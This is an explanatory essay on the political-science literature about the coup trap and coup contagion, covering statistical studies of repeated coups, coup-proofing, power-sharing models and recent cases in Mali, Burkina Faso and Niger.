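# The coup trap and what it implies for repeated AI-enabled seizures of power

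## The finding that one coup predicts another

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal seizure of executive power by soldiers or other state insiders using force or the threat of it. A country that has had one coup is more likely than other countries to have another. Political scientists call this a coup trap when the first coup itself raises the chance of the next. They developed the idea to explain chronic instability in Africa and Latin America. It is also relevant to a newer worry that a small group might seize a state by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters, because such a group could face a string of imitators or could keep power permanently.

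Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), in *Political Fragility*, counted 491 coups in 97 countries between 1950 and September 2023, about half of them successful. Around 80% of those countries had more than one; Bolivia had 23, Argentina 20 and Sudan 17. But the same counts would appear if some countries were permanently prone to coups, so repetition alone does not show that one coup makes another more likely.

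Researchers distinguish between coup plots that are never carried out, coup attempts, and successful coups, which are attempts that overthrow the government. Much of the later research uses the dataset from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011). The dataset includes only overt attempts and counts one as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. It leaves out plots because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. It also leaves out self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes unlawful powers.

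The coup trap is a claim about timing, so the natural measure for it is the hazard, which is the chance that a coup happens in a given period if none has happened since the last one. In a coup trap, the hazard is high just after a coup and falls as years pass without another.

### Poverty and coups, estimated together

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, tested whether one coup predicts another, using data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. The test was difficult because coups and poverty go together and each may cause the other. A poor state may be easy to capture, and a coup may frighten off investors and leave the country poorer. A simple comparison of coup rates in rich and poor countries would mix these two effects.

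The mixture contaminates the trap as well. If a coup makes a country poorer, and poverty then brings on the next coup, past coups will predict later ones even though the economic damage does all the work. Londregan and Poole therefore treated coups and income as a system. In outline, such a system has two equations:

*risk of a coup = a + b × income + c × past coups + other causes*

*income growth = d + e × coups + other causes*

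Here *b* is the effect of income on coups, *e* is the effect of coups on growth, and *c* is the trap. The "other causes" in the two equations may overlap, since a war or a failed harvest can slow growth and also unsettle the army. Estimating either equation alone therefore gives wrong results. Estimating them jointly works if each contains a variable that the other lacks. For example, a variable that shifts income and affects coups only through income lets the researcher measure the effect of income on coups without the reverse effect mixed in. Because a coup either happens or does not, the ordinary methods for such systems do not fit, so Londregan and Poole drew on techniques that the econometricians James Heckman and Whitney Newey had developed for yes-or-no outcomes.

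Londregan and Poole found that low income raises the risk of a coup, that a past coup raises the risk of another even after the joint estimation, and that coups have little effect on income growth. If coups barely slow growth, poverty cannot be the main link between one coup and the next. This conflicts with a popular version of the coup trap. The Globalist's *Thailand, Ghana and the Military "Coup Trap"* (2005), an extract from a book by the economist Benjamin Friedman, describes a loop in which poverty fosters coups and instability in turn depresses growth. However, Aya and Tucker (2026), in *Political Fragility*, have since estimated a larger economic cost of coups than Londregan and Poole did.

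Londregan and Poole's 1990 study, however, measured the after-effect of forcible changes of government in a broad sense, not just of coups. As Powell and Thyne point out, it used a collection of "irregular executive transfers" whose compilers said it did not match the classical definition of a coup. The collection covers seizures of power by groups outside the government, including rebellious minorities. Some of its events would now go into a dataset on civil wars.

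### African plots in 73-day steps

*Coup Traps*, a preliminary draft by Collier and Hoeffler (2005), covers only Africa but includes plots as well as coup attempts. They expected a trap because a ruler who took power by force has a weak case for saying that nobody else may do the same. Their data, which the political scientist Patrick McGowan gathered from published reports, include 145 plots that went no further, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups from 1960 to 2001. They assumed that every attempt began as a plot, so their main analysis counts all three kinds of event as plots.

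Coup plots, attempts and successful coups often occur close together. Burkina Faso had three plots, an attempt and a coup in 1983, and Togo had five attempts in 1991. Recording only whether anything happened in a given year loses most of this information. Collier and Hoeffler therefore divided each year into five periods of 73 days and allowed at most one event per period. When two events fell in the same period, they moved one to the nearest empty period of that year. After they dropped cases with missing economic data, 6,970 periods and 254 plots remained.

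They then fitted a probit model, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each of a country's characteristics by a weight, adds the results into a single score *z*, and converts that score into a probability with the cumulative normal curve, so that *P(plot) = Φ(z)*. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of −2 gives about 2.3%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best match the periods in which plots did and did not occur. The characteristics in their main version are income per head, its growth rate, the time since the last plot, the time since independence, and "ethnic dominance", which they define as the largest ethnic group making up between 45% and 90% of the population.

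For a country with average values on all five variables, the estimated risk of a plot in any 73-day period was 2.17%. Over the five such periods in a year, that compounds to a 10.4% risk of at least one plot. Doubling the time since the last plot cuts the risk per period by 62.7%, while doubling income cuts it by only 14.3% and four extra percentage points of economic growth cut it by 7.5%.

The average time since the last plot in Collier and Hoeffler's data is about 8.7 years, so "doubling" it means going more than seventeen years without a plot. The same figures also give the risk just after a plot, which Collier and Hoeffler do not report. The score *z* is linear in time, so cutting the gap from its average to zero raises *z* by as much as doubling the average gap lowers it.

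| An otherwise average country | Risk of a plot in 73 days | Risk in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a plot | about 5% | about 23% |
| 8.7 years after a plot (the average) | 2.17% | 10.4% |
| 17.4 years after a plot | about 0.8% | about 4% |
| 8.7 years after a plot, with income doubled | about 1.9% | about 9% |

Collier and Hoeffler added three commonly suspected causes of coups to the model one at a time: the degree of democracy, income inequality and natural resource rents. None was close to statistically significant (p-values of 0.94, 0.48 and 0.71), though the inequality test used a third fewer observations than the main model and could have missed a modest effect. The time since the last plot stayed clearly significant in each of these versions. It also stayed clearly significant when they went back to whole years and used three more conventional models, but income and growth did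 not. The time since the last plot lost significance when they added military spending per soldier, their proxy for army pay, but they had that figure for so few countries that the sample shrank to 775 periods.

The coup trap is measured mainly from plots, and when the authorities foil a plot in advance, the regime is the only source for it. A ruler who has just taken power by force has good reason to announce conspiracies and arrest rivals, which would produce a cluster of reported plots after each coup even if nobody was plotting. Collier and Hoeffler recognized this problem and repeated the analysis on the 144 attempts and 61 successful coups for which they had full data, since these events are much harder to invent. The time since the last event still predicted both. Invented plots therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, though they may have contributed to the 62.7% figure, which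 is for plots.

Among the 144 attempts in their data, those that came after a longer quiet spell were more likely to succeed. They pass over this result, but it suggests that a recent upheaval leads to more attempts without making each one more likely to succeed.

### After-effect or lasting difference

The risk of a coup can fall with time since the last one even if there is no coup trap. For example, two countries might have constant yearly risks of 20% in country A and 2% in country B, with no coup changing the odds of another. A researcher who pools their histories will find a risk of 18% in the year after a coup, because about nine in ten of the coups happened in A. The pooled risk drops to 10% after one year without a coup and to 4% after ten, because most ten-year stretches without a coup occur in B. This decline looks much like the one in Collier and Hoeffler's data.

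Now suppose instead that A and B are alike. Each has a risk of 4% in normal times, and a coup raises it to 20% for the following five years. Statisticians call this state dependence, because the past coup itself changes the risk of another. Pooled figures could look much the same in either case, but researchers can tell the two apart by comparing each country with itself. Under state dependence, a country's risk is higher soon after a coup than it is later, whereas a country with a fixed risk of 20% is equally likely to have a coup in both periods. To make that comparison, researchers give every country its own baseline, known as a country effect or fixed effect.

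Under state dependence, preventing one coup also prevents some of those that would have followed, but if all the clustering comes from lasting differences between countries, preventing one coup does not change the chance of another.

Collier and Hoeffler deny that fixed effects explain why coups keep happening in the same places. In their view, each new plot comes before the danger from the last one has passed. Their published tables do not support so firm a claim, because none of the regressions includes country effects, and the five characteristics in the main model cannot account for every difference between Burkina Faso and Botswana. They measured a hazard that falls steeply with time, but their explanation for it remains a conjecture.

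### What later studies add

Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, ran the comparison with country effects. They collected 66 proposed causes of coups from 42 earlier studies and tested them on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, a period with 465 coups. Their method, extreme bounds analysis, guards against results that depend on a flattering choice of variables. It starts from a base set of variables that most studies share, adds up to three others in every possible combination, and records how often the result for each variable holds up. This required more than three million regressions. A variable counted as robust if over 90% of the distribution of its estimates lay on the same side of zero.

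The base model included a yes-or-no variable for whether the country had had a coup since 1950 or its independence, and the number of months since the latest one. With baselines only for world regions, both variables performed well. The yes-or-no variable was statistically significant in 99% of the regressions and added an average of 1.3 percentage points to the monthly risk, before any reduction for the time since the last coup. This is a large increase, since the average monthly risk is at most 1%. Income and democracy, two variables favoured in the older literature, failed the test.

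With a separate baseline for each country, the yes-or-no variable no longer predicted coups, and its average estimate turned slightly negative. Gassebner and colleagues attribute this to the variable's lack of variation within a country, since it switches at most once, from no to yes. The comparison is also biased against finding a positive effect, because in any country where the variable switches, the period before the switch ends in a coup by definition.

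The time since the last coup held up better. Gassebner and colleagues included it in plain, squared and cubed form so that the risk could follow a curve. Each term fell just short of their threshold on its own, but the three together remained significant, with a median p-value of about three in a million. The average p-value was much higher, at 0.089, so the effect fades in some combinations of variables. Even so, a country's own coup risk does seem to depend on how recently it had a coup, which fixed differences between countries cannot explain.

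Temporary troubles can also explain why one coup predicts another. Country effects remove only what stays constant for the whole period, and a five-year feud within the officer corps may produce three coups in a row without any of them causing the others. Government crises and purges were also correlated with coups in these regressions, whichever baselines Gassebner and colleagues used. They claim only correlation, which seems right.

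Latin American history gives another reason to doubt that coup-proneness is a fixed trait. Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, studied 18 countries across the twentieth century and found that recent coups raised the risk of overthrow, but that the cycle ended where open political competition took hold. Lehoucq (2026), in *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, compiled more than 320 coups in 18 countries between 1900 and 2014. By his account, half a dozen countries escaped the trap, including Costa Rica and Uruguay through negotiated elections and Mexico through a durable autocracy. A country's baseline risk of a coup can evidently change within a few decades. Lehoucq's models, which estimate that risk from political conditions, correctly predict 80% of the successful coups.

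A past coup is a useful warning sign for forecasters whether it causes the next one or only indicates a fragile state. Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2025), in *State Fragility*, trained a machine-learning model whose structural predictors include recent and frequent coups, poverty and poor governance. They tested it on data from 2020 to 2022, which they had kept out of training. Nine of the ten countries that had a coup in that period were among the 25 the model ranked as most at risk.

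*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project at the London School of Economics, has the furthest-reaching data, covering 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. It predicted a risk about 10 percentage points higher for countries that had had a coup in the past five years. Military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. That ranking may understate the importance of past coups, because officers who have taken over a government often keep influence over it afterwards, and a model that includes both variables will then attribute part of the past coup's effect to military influence. The models missed the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 and of Brazil's government buildings two years later. Neither country had had a recent coup that could have raised its predicted risk.

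## Why a coup invites another, and when a ruler becomes hard to remove

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why one coup might lead to the next. The first coup may weaken soldiers' sense that seizing power is wrong, show officers that a coup can work, split the army into hostile groups, or make the country poorer. But a new ruler who survives the first dangerous years may gather so much control that nobody inside the regime can mount a coup with a fair chance of success.

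### Legitimacy

Collier and Hoeffler argue that the main obstacle to a coup is the army's loyalty, because plotters use the government's own troops, while rebels have to raise an army and pay it for years. A government can buy that loyalty with pay and privileges or earn it by being legitimate in soldiers' eyes. Winning an election or a civil war helps, and so does a long time in office. A ruler fresh from a coup has none of these advantages, and the next group of officers can reuse any excuse the ruler gives for having used force. If the regime lasts, people get used to it and the danger of another coup fades.

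This theory fits a coup risk that falls with time, but it fits other evidence less well. If legitimacy restrains soldiers, elected governments should face fewer plots, yet Collier and Hoeffler found that the degree of democracy made no difference. They acknowledge the problem and suggest that different things make a government legitimate at home and abroad. That may be true, but it leaves the theory with few testable predictions other than that the risk falls with time.

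Another problem, which they do not discuss, is that their main measure, the time since the last plot, includes many plots that failed. A failed plot leaves the old government in place with whatever legitimacy it had, so on their theory it should do much less harm than a successful coup. A better test would compare what happens after failed plots with what happens after successful coups.

### Expectations

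The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. When a coup begins, most officers have not taken a side. They want to avoid ending up with the losers, so they try to guess what everyone else will do. For example, ten commanders might each be willing to join if at least five of the others do. All of them will join if they expect the coup to succeed, and none will if they expect it to fail. The same army with the same grievances can therefore produce a successful coup or a failed one, depending on what its commanders expect.

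This is why plotters hurry to a radio station to announce that they have won, and why a small mistake can make a coup fail. Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, recall that the Spanish plotters of 1981 forgot to cut the king's phone line, and he used it to call loyal officers and advise them to stay out of the coup.

A past coup changes what officers expect of each other. Officers who have watched a government fall know that troops may follow the plotters, and they know that their colleagues have seen it too. The political scientist Andrew Little has modelled this kind of learning formally. Goemans and Marinov suggest that armies with experience of coups also develop a playbook, so the next plotters remember practical steps such as securing the phone lines.

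The weakness of this explanation is that if only expectations mattered, successful coups would encourage further attempts but failed ones would discourage them. Collier and Hoeffler also found a lower success rate soon after an earlier coup event, which seems odd if recent coups make everyone expect success. But high expectations may tempt weaker plotters to try, and a government that has just survived an attack will be on its guard.

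### Divided armies

Kristen Harkness, who studies African militaries, traces many repeated coups to rulers who build an army around their own ethnic group. Officers from other groups fear for their careers, and perhaps their lives, and stage a coup before they are purged. If they win, they may rebuild the army around their own group, which gives the officers they exclude the same reason to stage another coup.

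Sierra Leone went through most of this sequence. A coup kept Siaka Stevens from taking office after he won the 1967 election, and another in 1968 put him in power. Stevens then drew 80% of new soldiers from northern ethnic groups and pensioned off officers from the Mende, a southern group. In 1970 he began to purge officers who were Temne, a northern group that had been allied with him. In March 1971 John Bangura, a Temne who headed the army and had led the 1968 coup, took charge of an attempt to overthrow Stevens. It nearly worked, but the army's third-in-command denounced it on the radio, and other senior officers then arrested Bangura.

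Collier and Hoeffler's results are at least compatible with this explanation. Ethnic and religious diversity in the population had no clear effect on the risk of a plot, though the risk was modestly higher where one group was dominant. They suggest this is because African governments recruit soldiers selectively, so the army's makeup does not match the population's.

However, rulers who already fear a coup have the most reason to fill the army with their own people, so ethnic recruitment may be partly a result of coup risk. Such recruitment can also end a series of coups. After 1971 Stevens purged the Temne officers, brought in troops from neighbouring Guinea and created a separate armed force. He stayed in power until he retired in 1985.

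### Poverty

Poverty could be the main link between one coup and the next. Londregan and Poole's finding that coups barely slow growth would rule this out, but newer estimates of the damage are much larger. Grier, Grier and Moncrieff (2025) estimate in *Uncertain Times* that a successful coup leaves income per head 10–12% lower after five years. They attribute most of the loss to lower investment, a weaker rule of law and more repression.

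Londregan and Poole estimated coups and growth as a joint system, on data up to 1982 that included more than coups. Grier and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in income after a coup and subtracts the change over the same years in countries without one. The result is the effect of the coup, provided that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Their version is "doubly robust", meaning that it combines a model of which countries have coups with a model of how incomes develop, and gives the right answer if either model is right. It also looks five years ahead, so it picks up slow-building damage that a study of yearly growth could miss.

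This comparison could still mislead if an economic crisis caused both the coup and the slump that followed. Meyersson (2016) addresses this in *Political Man on Horseback* by comparing successful coups with failed ones, assuming that countries where coups failed were in similar trouble. He found that overthrowing a democratic government lowered growth by as much as 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade, leaving income about 10–12% lower by the end. In countries that were already autocratic, the effects were smaller, uncertain and sometimes positive. This weakens the poverty explanation, because a coup that soon follows another often targets an autocracy that the first one installed.

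Even the larger estimates of lost income are too small to explain the trap. In Collier and Hoeffler's data, doubling income cuts the risk of a plot by only 14.3%, so losing 12% of income would raise the risk by no more than about 3%. The slower growth during the decline would add perhaps another 5%. Yet a country that has just had a plot faces more than twice the risk of an average one.

Poverty seems to matter more once a plot is under way. In Collier and Hoeffler's data, plots in poorer countries were more likely to lead to an attempt, and attempts there were more likely to succeed. They interpret this as a sign that poorer states are too weak to stop plotters. If so, the damage to the rule of law that Grier and colleagues describe may raise the risk of another coup more than the lost income does.

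### How a ruler escapes the threat

All four explanations concern the danger to a new ruler. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik asks how a ruler can escape that danger. A dictator cannot govern alone and has to share power with allies such as ministers and commanders. No court can enforce their bargain. If the dictator starts taking more than the agreed share, the allies' only real sanction is a coup, and they may lose everything if it fails. They also see only part of what the dictator is doing, so they may attempt a coup too late or without good reason.

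The allies' choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a coup succeeds, *W* what the allies gain if it does, *L* what they are left with if it fails, and *S* what they keep if they let the dictator push them aside. A coup is worth the risk only if

*p × W + (1 − p) × L > S*

Suppose, for illustration, that *W* is 100, *L* is 0 and *S* is 30, so a coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 30%. That chance starts at 60% and falls by 10 points with each power grab that goes unanswered. After three such grabs it is 30%, and a coup is no longer worth attempting. If the allies notice only one grab in four in time to respond, about a third of dictators would be overthrown before reaching that point, and the rest would become too secure for their allies to credibly threaten.

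Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the ruler's allies can still threaten a coup and "established" once they cannot. In his model, the risk of a coup can also fall with time because the ruler has become stronger, whether or not anyone regards the regime as more legitimate. The reason matters when the ruler dies or retires, because a tradition of legitimate government might survive the change, but a successor has to rebuild personal control.

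Ruling councils, parties and parliaments can restrain a dictator, but Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that they do so only as long as the dictator's allies could credibly rebel. When the balance of power shifts toward the dictator, he discards them. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 leading a council of twelve officers. After some of its members organized a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five members, and he abolished it two years later.

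Failed coups often speed up a ruler's accumulation of personal power. The ruler learns who is disloyal and gains a reason to purge them, while the remaining allies see that a rival faction might have taken their places. On an index of dictators' personal power that runs from 0 to 1, the average rise was 0.06 in a year with a failed coup and 0.009 in a year without one. In the two years after a failed coup, the typical score rose from about 0.37 to 0.50, mostly because rulers gained control over the security forces. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Failed assassinations and new civil wars had no similar effect, so the pattern is not just a response to any violent shock.

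Gaddafi survived one coup attempt in Libya, then put down others in 1980 and 1993. A failed coup can therefore lead to more attempts while making each less likely to succeed. This would explain the low success rate of closely spaced attempts in Collier and Hoeffler's data.

A ruler who is safe from coups still faces other threats. *Reshaping the Threat Environment* (Chin, Escribà-Folch and colleagues, 2022) found that opponents change their methods as a dictator's personal power grows. At first, insiders stage coups that replace the leader but keep the regime. At middling levels of power, coups tend to bring down the whole regime, and at the highest levels, rivals turn increasingly to assassination.

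### The price of coup-proofing

Rulers try to protect themselves through coup-proofing, which means making a coup harder to carry out. A standard measure is to build a presidential guard or a paramilitary force alongside the army, so that no single group of commanders can be sure of winning. Spending more on the army does not seem to help. Collier and Hoeffler found no sign that it lowered the risk of a plot. When they allowed for the fact that threatened governments may spend more, higher spending was associated with more plots, a result they present as provisional.

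Rival forces work better, but they come with a higher risk of civil conflict. Powell had earlier found that they make coup attempts rarer and less likely to succeed. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) draws on that finding and examines civil conflict in 49 African countries from 1970 to 2000. With other characteristics at their median values, a country with one ground force capable of resisting a coup had a 1.1% risk of a new civil conflict in a given year. The risk was 1.8% with two such forces, 3.2% with three and 5.9% with four.

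Powell's explanation is that coup-proofing makes armies worse at fighting. Units that are supposed to check each other cannot fight well together, and rulers promote officers for loyalty instead of skill. Rulers also keep the best troops close to them. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, refused to send his elite division to the front even when rebels were advancing. The figures are correlations, and rulers may build extra forces because they expect a rebellion. Still, Powell's argument helps explain why some rulers seem reckless about a distant rebellion, since officers in the capital can remove them much faster than rebels can.

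### When coup leaders give up power

Whether a coup leader stays in power also depends on foreign governments. Goemans and Marinov found that 25% of the successful coups between 1960 and 1990 led to a competitive election within five years, compared with 74% of those between 1991 and 2004. The coup leader was out of power after more than three-quarters of the elections with data.

In one model, a coup leader compares the chance of keeping power with the value of the policies that voters would choose, and calls an election if the value of those policies is greater. After the Cold War, Western governments lowered the chance of keeping power by tying aid to elections. Consistent with this, countries that depended more on Western aid held elections sooner after a coup, but only after the Cold War. This pressure should also deter some coups, because it makes seizing power less attractive.

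Goemans and Marinov conclude that most coups before 1990 durably installed their leaders in power. The 25% figure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a country that held no election for five years may have kept its first coup leader or may have lost him to another coup. The measure therefore can't distinguish a country in the coup trap from one under a lasting dictator.

### Mali and Burkina Faso

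In two recent African cases, a second coup soon followed the first, and the ruler it brought to power stayed. In August 2020 a group of Malian colonels led by Assimi Goïta overthrew the elected president, Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta. They accepted a retired officer, Bah N'Daw, as interim president, with Goïta as his deputy. In May 2021 N'Daw dropped two of the colonels from the cabinet, and Goïta had him arrested and took the presidency.

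In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba overthrew the elected president in January 2022 and blamed him for failing to contain jihadist insurgents. Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Damiba eight months later and made the same complaint about him.

A dataset would record two coups in each country, but the second ones had different causes. Burkina Faso is close to Collier and Hoeffler's account, since Damiba's successor justified force the same way Damiba had. In Mali the same man led both coups, so the second did not imitate another leader's. It is closer to Svolik's model, because N'Daw moved against his military partners while they could still remove him, and they did.

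Goïta has lasted much longer. Alwihda Info's *Cinq ans de transition au Mali* (2026) describes the celebration of his fifth anniversary as transition president in Bamako on 7 June 2026. Hessoun's *Mali : Assimi Goïta réunit les chefs d'état-major et fixe ses priorités militaires* (2026) reports that he was still head of state and supreme commander on 24 November, when he called in his military chiefs to review the country's security. Traoré was still in power three years after his coup, and by then his government had announced several foiled plots, though such announcements are hard to check.

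The most visible threat to Goïta now comes from outside his regime. An offensive on 25 April 2026 hit the center of Mali's power structure, according to Africa Intelligence's *Iyad ag Ghali's coalition and Goïta brace for a decisive showdown* (2026), and he has since relied on more support from Moscow. His opponents are JNIM, a jihadist coalition linked to al-Qaeda, and the FLA, a northern separatist movement. This resembles the exchange of coup risk for civil war risk that Powell describes, although the insurgency is much older than Goïta's rule. Losing a war can also revive the danger of a coup. Shortly before Mali's March 2012 coup, soldiers openly complained about how the then president was handling a rebellion.

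### Ways out of the trap

Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán found that open political competition ended the cycle in parts of Latin America, which fits several of these explanations. Politicians who can win an election have less reason to seek the army's support, and an elected president has set no example of taking power by force. Costa Rica went further and abolished its army after a civil war in 1948.

Mexico left the trap under an authoritarian system that did not depend on one man. For most of the twentieth century the ruling party replaced the president every six years, so ambitious politicians could wait their turn instead of plotting. Stevens's escape in Sierra Leone did not last as long. Stevens had disarmed and purged the army to protect himself, and he left it in that state when he handed the presidency to a loyal general, Joseph Momoh. A rebellion broke out in 1991, and the following year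 a group of junior officers, some of them back from the front, overthrew Momoh.

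## Whether coups spread from one country to another

Sub-Saharan Africa had five coups in the first two months of 1966. Clusters like this led researchers to suspect that a coup in one country raises the chance of coups in others, a hypothesis called coup contagion. If they are right, the coup trap extends across borders, and preventing a coup in one country would also protect its neighbours.

### Three explanations for a bunch of coups

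Coups can bunch together through contagion, where one coup helps to cause another elsewhere. For example, nationalist soldiers known as the Free Officers overthrew Egypt's king in 1952, and officers who wanted to repeat their success seized power in Iraq six years later. A common shock, such as a global recession, can also push several countries toward a coup at about the same time. A third explanation is clustering, where countries prone to coups for their own reasons happen to be neighbours. If coups are ten times as likely in Latin America as in Europe, then a Latin American coup is ten times as likely as a European one to be followed soon by another in the same region, even if no coup affects any other.

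Simple counts of coups that follow a neighbour's coup can make coincidence look like contagion. In *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) cite a 1974 observation that 38% of first coup attempts in sub-Saharan African countries came in the year after a coup in a neighbouring country. A similar figure could arise by chance. If a country has four neighbours, each with a 10% risk of a coup in any year, at least one of them will have a coup in about a third of all years, so about a third of first attempts would follow a neighbour's coup even if coups did not spread.

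### A test from 1975

Li and Thompson (1975), in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis*, ran an early systematic test of whether coups spread between countries. They counted successful and failed military coups from 1946 to 1970, worldwide and in selected regions, and checked which statistical models fit the counts.

The Poisson model describes events that happen independently at a constant rate. If a region averages one coup a year, the model predicts no coups in 37% of years and three or more in only 8%. In the "contagious Poisson" model, each coup raises the chance of the next, so years with no coups and years with several are both more common. Another model related each year's count to earlier counts. Li and Thompson concluded that coups influence later coups in other countries. They called their evidence "systematic if not overwhelming", and it varied by region and period.

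But a good fit for the contagious model does not prove contagion. King explains in *Variance Specification in Event Count Models* that independent events produce the same distribution of counts if their underlying rate varies in a certain way. The table illustrates this with three imaginary regions that all average one coup a year. In the first, coups are independent and their rate is constant. In the second, the rate starts each year at 0.69 and rises by 0.69 with every coup. In the third, coups are independent but their rate is higher in some years than in others.

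| Coups in a year | Constant rate | Each coup raises the rate | Rate differs between years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 37% | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 18% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Three or more | 8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The last two columns are identical, so yearly totals cannot distinguish contagion from a run of bad years. Li and Thompson recognized this limitation, as Miller and colleagues note. Regional totals also don't show which country had each coup. If one coup in Bolivia leads to another there, the total is the same as if Bolivia and Peru had one each. Some apparent contagion may therefore have been the effect of the coup trap within single countries.

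In later regional studies, Lutz and Lunde each found that coups spread between African countries, whereas Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán found that a coup in one Latin American country made coups in neighbouring countries less likely. Only the Latin American study accounted for coups being more likely in some periods than others.

### More than a million models

Miller and colleagues tried to separate the three explanations using Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2010, which include 448 coup attempts. In outline, each of their models has this form:

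*risk of a coup attempt = baseline for the region + effect of the year + c × recent coups elsewhere + other causes*

Here *c* measures contagion. The regional baseline accounts for clustering, and the year effect accounts for worldwide shocks or trends. A shock that hit only one region could still make *c* look positive, so the design is slightly biased toward finding contagion.

Miller and colleagues tested several definitions of "elsewhere", including countries in the same region, direct neighbours, military allies, countries with the same official language and members of the same trading community. They also weighted every country by its distance or by the amount of trade. For each version they used extreme bounds analysis, the method Gassebner and colleagues applied to the causes of coups. They re-estimated the model under every combination of debatable choices, such as which control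 variables to include and whether to count foreign coups over the past one, two, five or ten years. This produced nearly 1.2 million models.

Only 2.1% of Miller and colleagues' estimates showed a positive and statistically significant effect of foreign coups on coup attempts, compared with the roughly 2.5% expected by chance if there were no contagion. When they used coups in the region to predict successful coups instead of attempts, 95.3% of the estimates were negative, 40.2% of them significantly so. When they weighted foreign coups by trade, 80% of the estimates were positive, but only about one in six was significant.

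Coups might still spread under special conditions, so they also looked at each decade and region separately. They found no significant effect in any of them, including Africa and the Cold War decades. Foreign coups also had no more influence on countries that had had their own coup in the past five years than on other countries. This is evidence against the idea that a foreign coup sets off another in countries that the coup trap has already made vulnerable.

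Miller and colleagues then applied the method to seven other kinds of event. Protests spread by almost every route they tested, democratic transitions spread within regions, and civil wars and revolutions spread only to nearby countries. They explain the contrast between protests and coups by arguing that demonstrators have more to learn from abroad than officers do. Demonstrators need a signal that others will turn out too, and most have never organized an uprising. Officers already know how to use force, and a few plotters can talk in private. Their success depends on the loyalty of particular units at home, and a foreign coup reveals little about that. This fits Singh's account of coups as a coordination problem, but seven kinds of event are too few to show that how much participants can learn from abroad determines whether an event spreads.

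### Rulers also watch foreign coups

A coup abroad could encourage plotters but also alert their government, and the two effects might cancel out. *Revisiting Coup Contagion*, a 2023 Foreign Policy Research Institute article by Jonathan Powell, Christopher Faulkner and Jaclyn Johnson, compares coups to rabies, which rarely spreads between people because they take such care to avoid it. Within a day of soldiers overthrowing Gabon's president in August 2023, the president of neighbouring Cameroon reshuffled his senior defence officials and Rwanda's president retired twelve generals.

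Miller and colleagues tested one version of this idea and found that governments did divide their ground forces among slightly more organizations after coups in their region. But they found no contagion among countries that had not done so either, so this precaution was probably not hiding it. They did not test purges, arrests or pay rises, so rulers may still be blocking some imitators in other ways.

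### The African wave since 2020

These data end in 2010, a decade before coups became common in Africa again. In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, Powell and Salah Ben Hammou counted eleven successful military takeovers on the continent between 2020 and mid-December 2025. Burkina Faso and Mali had two each, and Chad, Gabon, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Niger and Sudan had one each. Five other attempts failed, the last in Benin on 7 December 2025. No further takeover appears to have succeeded in 2026, although soldiers tried to seize power in Niger in August.

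Singh (2022) argues in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* that the early part of this wave was a coincidence among countries already prone to coups. Eight countries had coup attempts between February 2021 and February 2022, all of them in Africa except Myanmar. They were among the countries with the most attempts since 1950, and six had also had an attempt in the previous ten years, so officers there did not need a foreign example to know that a coup could succeed. West African officers whom Singh had interviewed about their part in earlier coups knew about coups abroad but said that these had played no part in their own calculations.

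The interviews are useful because statistics cannot show what plotters were thinking, but officers may justify a coup by their country's needs rather than admit copying one. Singh's evidence about past coups better explains where the wave occurred than when. The same countries were poor and coup-prone between 2015 and 2018, when coups in Africa were at a historic low. According to Powell, Faulkner and Johnson, 2021 alone had as many attempts as the previous six years combined. Something must have changed, unless this was an extraordinary run of chance.

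A common shock, most obviously the spread of jihadist insurgencies, could explain the coups. Singh doubts that the insurgencies are the cause, because insurgent violence in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, was deadlier in 2015 than in 2020, yet the region's only coup attempt between 2015 and 2018 was a failed one in Burkina Faso. Of the coups in 2021 and early 2022, only the one in Burkina Faso clearly grew out of soldiers' anger about a war. Another candidate is American counterterrorism strategy. In the Journal of Democracy's *How the United States Is Raising the Risk of African Coups*, Calin Trenkov-Wermuth and Alexander Noyes argue that this strategy is making coups more likely across West Africa. Singh had earlier pointed to studies that found no link between the amount of American military training and coup attempts, but the strategy involves more than training.

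The latest coup attempt had more to do with war than with contagion. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military ruler, Abdourahamane Tchiani, in the capital for several hours. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Ben Hammou attributes the attempt partly to frontline soldiers who were suffering the effects of a worsening insurgency. Tchiani had justified his own coup in 2023 by citing the previous government's failure to stop that insurgency. Although Ben Hammou believes coups spread between countries, his explanation of this attempt is domestic and much closer to the coup trap.

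### What plotters learn from the aftermath

Ben Hammou and Powell argue that the usual tests of whether coups spread are designed to detect the wrong thing. In their view, officers wait to see what happens to the leaders of a foreign coup rather than copying it as soon as they hear of it. They act only if the rewards look worth the risk and they have the means to succeed.

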